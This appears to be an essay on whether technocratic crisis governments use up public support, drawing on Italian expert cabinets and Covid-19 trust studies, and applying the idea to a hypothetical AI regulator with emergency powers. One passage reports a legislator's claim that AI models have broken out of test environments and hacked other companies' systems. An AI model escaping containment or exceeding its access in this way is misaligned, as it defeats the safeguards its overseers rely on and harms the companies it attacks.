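Expert rule may do harm that approval ratings don't measure, because people could approve of every expert prime minister and still come to think that elections decide very little. McDonnell argues that Monti's cabinet damaged the idea that democracy needs political parties, and Improta argues that a growing share of technocrats in Italian governments undermines the parties' central role.

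### Whether people want experts in office

Experts may make unpopular policies more acceptable. In a survey experiment in Italy, policy proposals generally received more support when they came from technocratic ministers. The effect was especially strong for proposals that conflicted with a respondent's ideology, and it disappeared for proposals the respondent already favored.

This is close to what the reservoir theory claims for a respected court. It is also what an expert government would most need, since people accept policies they like without persuasion. But the experiment only measured reactions to written proposals. Someone who accepts a pension cut because an economist recommends it may change her mind when she has to work three more years.

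Most Italian parties supported the government at the time, which reduced partisan bias in the answers but made the setting unusual. If a large party had been attacking the technocrats, its supporters might have reacted differently. Among Italians generally, a preference for experts in government is associated with support for left-wing parties but not right-wing ones.

Distrust of politicians is one reason people want experts to govern. Across Europe, support for technocracy is higher among people who have less trust in representative institutions and among those who live in countries with a history of one-party dictatorship. Elsewhere, people who think they have little influence over politics, hold authoritarian values or see politicians as corrupt are more likely to favor replacing politicians with experts. Surprisingly, so are people who are active in civic life.

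In *Desires of technocracy in pandemic times*, Cena and Roccato studied 8,210 Italians between March and June 2021, during Draghi's first months in office. People who felt more vulnerable to Covid-19 tended to trust scientists more, and people who trusted scientists were more favorable to technocratic government. The second link was stronger among people with little trust in parliament.

An expert government may therefore be popular with people who have little loyalty to democratic institutions. Its approval rating is then a poor guide to support for the democratic system, and the rating can fall without parliament or democracy losing support.

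### Lockdowns and the early rise in support

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses an online survey that happened to be running in fifteen Western European countries in March 2020. Seven of the countries began strict national lockdowns during the survey: Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The researchers compared people who answered before their country's lockdown began with people who answered afterward. The two groups were similar in age, education and political ideology, so differences in their answers were unlikely to result from the makeup of the groups.

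After a lockdown began, the share of people intending to vote for the prime minister's or president's party was about 4 percentage points higher. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy were each higher by about 3% of the full scale. On the survey's five-step trust scale, that equals about one person in eight moving up a step. Closing schools or workplaces made no difference.

Bol and colleagues inferred that people understood why lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments that imposed them. If so, people were rewarding the decision rather than its results, because a lockdown takes weeks to reduce deaths.

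In *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, Schraff (2021) offered a different explanation. A Dutch survey from the same month showed that trust had already been rising before the lockdown, and the lockdown's apparent effect disappeared once he allowed for a trend that could speed up or slow down. Infections, however, had a robust effect on trust. As the virus spread, people's views of the economy and their trust in others predicted their political trust less well. Schraff concluded that anxious people were clinging to their institutions as a "lifebuoy".

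Bol and colleagues controlled for deaths and for a steady daily trend, and neither had a significant effect. But infections were accelerating in March 2020. If the rise in trust was also accelerating, a steady trend would not fully capture it, and some of the remainder could look like an effect of the lockdown.

Later research on the Netherlands supports both sides. *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag*, a 2023 panel study, found that trust rose more among people who were afraid of infection, but did not respond to worries about isolation or the economy. Hegewald and Schraff's *Who rallies around the flag?* found that the rise was especially large among older people, who were in the most danger. In *Meer dan een politieke vertrouwenspiek* (2021), however, Dutch people who explained their answers in their own words credited the authorities' handling of the crisis. Fear may have made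 people pay attention to the government, whose response may then have impressed them.

If fear raises trust, a government gains support at first whatever it does, and loses that support when people feel safer. If people instead reward firm action, a government can gain support by imposing a severe restriction that they consider necessary.

Under either explanation, early lockdowns are not a good test of whether support for an institution leads people to accept decisions they dislike, because lockdowns were not unpopular. Algan, Cohen and colleagues, in *Trust in Scientists in Times of Pandemic*, measured support for restrictions such as closing schools and shops on a scale from 0 to 1. Even people who distrusted scientists averaged 0.74 across 2020.

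The Covid-19 crisis raised trust in March 2020, but the increase did not last everywhere. Trust in Austria's government returned almost to normal within months. A June 2020 experiment in *When Distrust Goes Viral* randomly varied whether Europeans answered questions about Covid-19 before or after questions about institutions. Those who answered the Covid-19 questions first reported less trust in politicians, the media and the European Union.

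### Fatigue as restrictions continued

In *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), Jørgensen, Bor and colleagues used 49,116 survey responses to track opinion in eight Western countries from September 2020 to July 2021. They defined fatigue as feeling unable to keep up with the restrictions. It rose over time and when restrictions became more severe, but fell when more people were dying of Covid-19. In the panel data, people who became more fatigued also became more discontented, for example more likely to support protests or believe in conspiracy theories.

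People found restrictions easier to bear when a rising death toll made the danger obvious. This suggests they did not judge restrictions only by results, since more deaths should then have made them less patient. Aarhus University's *Pandemic fatigue fuelled political mistrust across Europe and the United States* concludes that governments should tighten restrictions when the situation requires it and loosen them when it does not.

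Some of the same researchers had interviewed people in Denmark, Hungary, Italy and the United States in April, June and December 2020. Bor, Jørgensen and Petersen (2023), in *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity*, found that several measures of support for the political system fell between April and December. Support tended to fall more among people whose sense of burden grew more. Support for democracy as a form of government did not decline, which fits Easton's view that the most general loyalties are the hardest to shift.

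April 2020 is a misleading starting point because the pandemic had just raised trust. A later fall may only be a return to normal, so researchers also need surveys from before the crisis.

In *From rally to reality*, Zoch and Wamsler (2024) compared the answers of 6,501 people in Germany in two rounds of interviews before the pandemic with the same people's answers in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22. People rated their trust in nine institutions, including the federal government, parliament, the constitutional court, the police and the press, from 1 to 4. In the first pandemic winter, average trust was 0.14 points (about a third of a standard deviation) higher than before the pandemic, and hardly anyone had become less trusting. A year later, average trust was 0.09 points lower than before the pandemic.

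The changes behind that average varied by institution. In the second winter, the core political institutions that had led the response were still trusted more than before the pandemic, though much less than in the first winter. Trust in the police and social media had fallen the most from its earlier level. The University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust* (2025) extended the results to 2023 and found that trust in television had recovered, but trust in the police and print media still had not.

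The police enforced curfews and bans on gatherings that politicians had ordered. Some of the resulting loss of public support may have fallen on the police because people dealt with them in person. A government could therefore think that a crisis had not reduced its support while the agencies that carried out its orders were losing theirs.

Zoch and Wamsler attribute the later fall in trust partly to stricter restrictions, but the evidence for this is thin. After they accounted for local infection rates, trust in the second winter was 0.08 points below its pre-pandemic level. Adding local restrictions to the model reduced that figure to 0.05, as we would expect if restrictions explained some of the fall. But it also made the estimate about five times less precise, and no individual restriction had a statistically significant effect that winter, so restrictions could have had a large effect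 or none.

Other research suggests that people's opinions of the restrictions mattered. Schulz (2025), in *Political trust formation during the COVID-19 pandemic in Germany*, also found a sharp decline in trust and examined how party loyalty and views of the containment measures contributed to it. Zoch and Wamsler describe an Italian panel from 2019 to 2022 in which trust in parties and parliament rose strongly but briefly, then fell steeply. In Britain, Weinberg's *Longitudinal Study Shows Decline of Trust in Politicians During Covid-19* found that trust in politicians declined during the pandemic.

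The Italian panel covers part of Draghi's time in office, but the fall in trust cannot be attributed to expert rule, because Germany had a party government throughout and went through much the same sequence.

### Trust in scientists

Algan and colleagues surveyed people in twelve countries four times between March and December 2020. On average, 84% trusted scientists and 49% trusted their government. Coming to trust scientists raised a person's support for restrictions by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for coming to trust the government.

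The difference was larger for vaccination. People who trusted scientists were 23 percentage points more likely to be willing to get vaccinated than similar people who did not, compared with 10 points for trust in government. In the United States and Brazil, where the presidents opposed measures that scientists recommended, trust in government did not increase support for restrictions and may have reduced it. A government can therefore benefit from the public's trust in experts if it defers to them, but may turn its own supporters against their advice if it contradicts them.

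Scientists lost some public support during the pandemic. In France, the share of people who trusted them fell from 87% in March 2020 to 70% in December. Trust fell less in Italy and the United States. Some of this decline was probably a return to normal after an early surge. In Germany, *An anchor in troubled times* reports that 46% of people trusted science and research in September 2019. Trust jumped after the pandemic began, then fell part of the way back by November 2020.

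In the United States, however, trust fell below its earlier level. In Pew Research Center polls, 86% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in January 2019 and 87% in April 2020. Confidence fell to 73% by October 2023 and rose to 76% a year later, regaining about a fifth of the loss. Most of the change was among Republicans, whose confidence fell from 85% to 61% and then rose to 66%. Confidence among Democrats stayed close to 90%.

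Few other countries saw so large a loss. Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen (2024), in *Trust in scientific institutions and experts*, found that trust in science stayed high in Finland from April 2020 to March 2022. Trust in the health ministry fell early in the pandemic, and supporters of the right-wing Finns Party trusted both the ministry and the national health institute less than others did. In a survey for *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, 33% of people said their trust in scientists had grown during the pandemic and only 7% said it had fallen. People remember their earlier opinions badly, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, which looks beyond rich countries, also questions the popular belief that science is suffering a general crisis of trust.

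The decline in American trust therefore looks more like the result of a party dispute than an inevitable result of asking scientists for advice. If emergency advice were enough to use up trust, Democrats and Finns would have lost much of theirs too. Most of the US Supreme Court's loss of support also came from one party.

### Whether emergency rule uses up support

Support rose at first when governments imposed lockdowns. This contradicts the simplest version of the reservoir theory, which predicts that support should fall as soon as a government imposes heavy burdens. The rise doesn't contradict the theory's other prediction, that support should keep falling while the burdens last. In the earlier refill equation, the decision's initial drain on support was negative.

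The pandemic fits the pattern of a rise followed by a fall much better. But an institution has lost support only if it ends up below its pre-crisis level. By this test, Germany's federal government and parliament had not lost support by early 2022, while the police had. American scientists had lost support among Republicans. Because the same emergency can leave one institution with more support than before and another with less, it is misleading to speak of a single stock of legitimacy that all institutions draw on.

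Over several years, results probably matter more than who governs. Irish and Greek voters abandoned the parties that led them into austerity, and Monti's difficulties were more like those parties' than like Draghi's. But results cannot explain why support rose within days of a lockdown, or why people tolerated restrictions better when deaths were high. People seem to have asked then whether the burden was necessary.

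The same question may help explain what happened to Monti. In November 2011 Italians could see that their government might run out of money. By February 2013 its borrowing costs had fallen well below 7%, but the higher taxes and later retirement age remained. A government that ends an emergency removes the best argument for the sacrifices it demanded, and voters who no longer feel in danger may give it little credit for a disaster that did not happen.

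## Would expert crisis governance of AI use up public support?

Mario Monti's government had one main emergency to deal with and more than a year to do it. A body governing advanced AI might face several emergencies in a year, each requiring a quick decision about technology that few voters understand. It might use up its public support before it had to make its most important decision. The argument that this would happen has five premises:

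1. The body has a stock of public support.
2. Its emergency decisions would be unpopular.
3. Unpopular decisions would drain the stock.
4. The decisions would come faster than the stock could refill.
5. The body would need the stock later.

For example, a regulator might order a company to withdraw an AI model that millions of people use at work, because criminals are using it to attack hospitals. Over the next year the regulator issues a dozen similar orders, and each one annoys more people. When it tries to halt a far more dangerous model, legislators take away its powers because they expect voters to approve of the move.

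No expert body has yet governed an AI emergency, so the evidence on all five premises is indirect. Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, though it resembles Choper's advice that the Supreme Court should save its public support for the cases that need it most.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, comes closest to addressing this question. It predicts that restrictions will become more disruptive as daily life, the economy and the military come to depend on AI, and that many people may want development to continue. Public support for restraint could therefore shrink even if regulators never issued an order. But the paper also acknowledges that job losses or criminal misuse of AI could increase it.

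Other writers worry that emergency governments will have too much power, not too little support. A lecture published by the legal research group LawAI predicts that AI crises will expand the emergency powers of US presidents. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to suspend freedoms. If they are right, it might be good for an emergency government to lose public support after a year or two.

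### Who could hold emergency powers over AI

The European Commission already has some of these powers and is probably the closest existing equivalent to an expert body with power over advanced AI. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the companies that make them. National governments nominate the Commission's members, and a panel of independent scientists can warn it about dangerous models.

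Congress is considering three bills that would create a regulator inside the US Commerce Department. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how fast their models improve.

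The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. This authority is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July also let the Secretary suspend or restrict models, including those a company uses only internally, according to the blog post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

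The president chooses the Commerce Secretary, usually a politician or a business executive, so these orders would count as expert crisis governance only if the Secretary visibly deferred to specialists. The same is true of others who might hold emergency powers. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. President Trump has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). If an emergency happened this winter, politicians and their appointees would probably run the American response.

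The Commerce Department already made one such decision when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Fable because of a vulnerability. LawAI argues that even if the decision was justified, the government improvised it, relied on doubtful legal authority and gave the company no due process. That could weaken public support, since doubts about how the Supreme Court reached its 2012 health care decision made some people less loyal to the Court. A regulator with clear powers and a fair appeals process might lose less support for issuing the same order. Chatham House similarly recommends that governments prepare their options before a crisis, mainly so they can act quickly.

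### Whether a new agency would have support of its own

The European Commission has public support, but people's trust in it reflects their opinions of the EU as a whole rather than of its work on AI. An unpopular AI decision might therefore hardly change that trust.

A new American regulator would start with no record, and few people would have heard of it. It might benefit from public goodwill toward older institutions, as the European Central Bank may have done, but few Americans trust the federal government it would belong to. Its support among each party's voters might also rise or fall whenever the presidency passed from one party to the other.

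Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives some idea of how much public trust a new agency would start with. In October, Americans picked the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first, with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, and AI companies and an international organization got 21% each. 17% trusted none of the options.

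Specialists who join a federal agency are no longer outside the government, so the public might not trust the agency as much as it trusts independent experts. The regulator's design could affect this. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent organizations to check AI models, while under the SAFE AI Act the government would test them itself. If people trust experts because they are independent, a regulator that uses outside organizations may gain more of that trust.

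Even so, the 33% chose an imaginary agency from a list, and nobody knows whether they would still defend a real one after it made a decision they hated. It would have no courtroom symbols to encourage them, and the eighteen-country study of courts suggests that institutions need time to turn satisfaction into loyalty. A new agency may therefore have very little stored support to use up, which weakens the argument's first premise but also leaves the agency with little protection when its decisions are unpopular.

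### Whether people want experts or politicians to decide

Americans don't have much confidence in politicians' handling of AI. In a September poll reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it. Asked which party would do a better job, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

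Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) describes a poll in which voters of both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. This is weak evidence that voters would object to experts deciding, because the poll asked about billionaires. The poll was also commissioned by a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed.

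None of these polls reports a direct choice between experts and elected politicians. The Navigator result suggests that many Americans would like experts to have a large role. But people can trust experts to set safety standards and still want politicians to decide when to shut down a model that the economy relies on. The polls also don't show whether people would give either group emergency powers.

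### Whether restrictions would be unpopular

Most Americans currently want more restrictions on AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Thirty percent thought companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

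The demand for AI regulation crosses party lines. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans, 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*).

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found similar preferences in an experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of proposed regulations that varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), who would write them (governments or technology firms) and their scope (national or international). People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, about four times the effect of either of the other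 features.

In the survey, people's trust in their government was also unrelated to whether they thought AI needed regulation. A regulator might therefore not need much stored loyalty, because even people who distrust the government want it to regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg warn that regulators risk losing public confidence if their approach differs from what people want, and for AI that currently means doing too little about safety.

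People may like regulation in general and still dislike a particular order. The Quinnipiac question mentioned slower development, but none of these polls asked whether people would give up an AI model they already used. It is easy to support restrictions when the burden falls on somebody else. The early lockdowns were also popular, but people later grew tired of them.

The loss of public support would therefore depend heavily on the type of order. Stopping a company from releasing a new model takes nothing away from the public, while withdrawing a model that people use every day could disrupt their work. *The Closing Window* recommends letting people continue to use existing systems while governments restrain further development, which would reduce that loss.

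Party conflict could also make restrictions less popular. In September 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. President Trump opposes a slowdown because he thinks China would gain an advantage. If restrictions became a Democratic cause, Republicans might turn against the regulator, as they turned against scientists during the pandemic.

### Ten times as many decisions

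In the earlier worked example, a court with a baseline of 70 and a refill rate of 0.10 lost 1.5 points a quarter. If an AI emergency forced a regulator to make unpopular decisions ten times as often, a pace assumed here for illustration, it would lose 15 points a quarter.

Support falls from 70 to 55 in the first quarter, to 41.5 in the second, and to about 29, 18 and 9 over the next three, then runs out in the sixth. Refilling makes little difference at this pace, since support would run out in the fifth quarter without it.

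For the tenfold example to come true, the regulator would have to lose 15 points of support among the whole public every quarter, which would be extraordinary. Even *Dobbs* lowered support for the Supreme Court by only about 11 points in Clark and colleagues' study, and only among Democrats.

Making ten times as many decisions would probably not use up ten times as much support. The decisions would compete for the same news coverage, and most would be technical. Most people would probably take little notice of a routine order about safety tests. Some decisions would also be popular.

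The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with the same baseline and refill rate.

| Assumption | Net loss per quarter | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People notice and dislike every decision | 15 points | Support runs out in the sixth quarter |
| Half the decisions cost nothing, because people like them or don't notice them | 7.5 points | Support runs out after about six and a half years |
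| Half cost nothing, and visible successes add 3 points a quarter | 4.5 points | Support settles at 25 |
| Four-fifths cost nothing | 3 points | Support settles at 40 |
| People dislike every decision, but the emergency ends after two quarters | 15 points, then none | Support falls to 41.5 and recovers to about 51 a year later |

Support eventually runs out only if the average loss is more than 7 points a quarter, the most that refilling can restore. This limit is lower for an agency that starts with less support. With a baseline of 33, the share who chose a new agency in the Navigator poll, it would be 3.3 points a quarter, and losing 15 points a quarter would exhaust the agency's support in the third quarter.

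The equation also assumes that the regulator loses the same number of points each quarter, however few supporters remain. The people who were easiest to annoy would probably leave early, so later decisions might drive away fewer people. If each quarter's decisions instead drove away the same share of the remaining supporters (15 out of 70, or about 21%), support would level off at about 22 points. But the losses could also grow, as in the earlier example of a court losing its loyal public.

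The speed of crisis decisions might itself reduce public support. In ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson argues that democratic institutions may struggle to govern innovation at machine speed. A regulator with ten times as many decisions to make would be tempted to let AI make some of them. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that agencies undermine the state's right to govern if they use AI in ways that weaken their duty to give reasons and hear appeals. People might accept an order to shut down a model if officials explained it, but not if nobody could say who made the decision or why.

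### Credit for success and blame for inaction

Successes may add less support than the estimated three points a quarter, because people may not notice them. Slate (2023), in *Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox*, points out that older theories of emergency government expect the public to approve drastic measures afterward, once it has seen the threat they stopped. A government that acts on a forecast and prevents the disaster can't show the public that threat. If a regulator halts an AI model that would have caused a catastrophe, the public sees only that a company lost money and its product was never released.

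Smaller incidents could make the danger visible. Jacobs justified the SAFE AI Act by pointing out that companies' models had already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. During the pandemic, people found restrictions easier to bear when more people were dying. A regulator that acted soon after a serious, well-publicized attack might likewise gain support, at least for a while. But people might lose patience if no further attacks followed, even if the restrictions had prevented them.

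A government that does nothing can also lose support. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 67% of Americans disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI in the September poll. A teacher interviewed in Utah complained that Trump was letting AI companies do whatever they wanted. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, makes a similar complaint about Congress in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), saying that it failed to regulate social media and must not fail again.

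These figures don't show how much inaction reduces support. Many of the people who disapprove of Trump's handling of AI probably disapprove of nearly everything he does. AI also came last among the 13 issues in the poll that Gold described, so few people may have been angry enough about it to change their vote. That could change quickly. The share of Americans who named AI among their top five priorities for the president and Congress rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026.

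Any estimate of how much support a regulator loses by making emergency decisions should therefore subtract what it would lose by not making them. Suppose people blame the regulator for attacks it failed to prevent, and it loses 10 points of support a quarter by doing nothing. Its support would run out in the twelfth quarter instead of the sixth, but the public would have to live through the attacks.

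The regulator could also raise its baseline support by using its powers successfully, as some historians think the Bundesbank did. If a company obeyed an early order and the public saw good results, other companies might expect to have to obey the next one. But if an early order failed or proved unnecessary, they could just as easily learn to resist.

### Whether saving support would help later

An order to halt an advanced AI model may need the cooperation of only one company, whereas a lockdown needs that of millions of people. The company has to obey whether or not the public likes the order. Public support would still matter indirectly, because politicians can more easily overrule unpopular regulators.

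AI regulators have weaker legal protection than the European Central Bank. Congress could abolish the proposed American regulator with an ordinary law, and the EU could amend the AI Act without changing its treaties. These regulators would therefore depend more on allies in the legislature, and public support would help them keep those allies.

But a regulator could keep broad public support and still lose its powers. A voter who likes AI regulation but cares more about the cost of living may not punish a politician for weakening it, while an AI company that could lose billions from regulation has a strong reason to fight it.

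A regulator that delayed acting to preserve public support might find that support less useful later. If *The Closing Window* is right that people will become more dependent on AI, an order that would annoy a few enthusiasts today could disrupt most workplaces in a few years. The order would then lose the regulator much more support than waiting might have saved.
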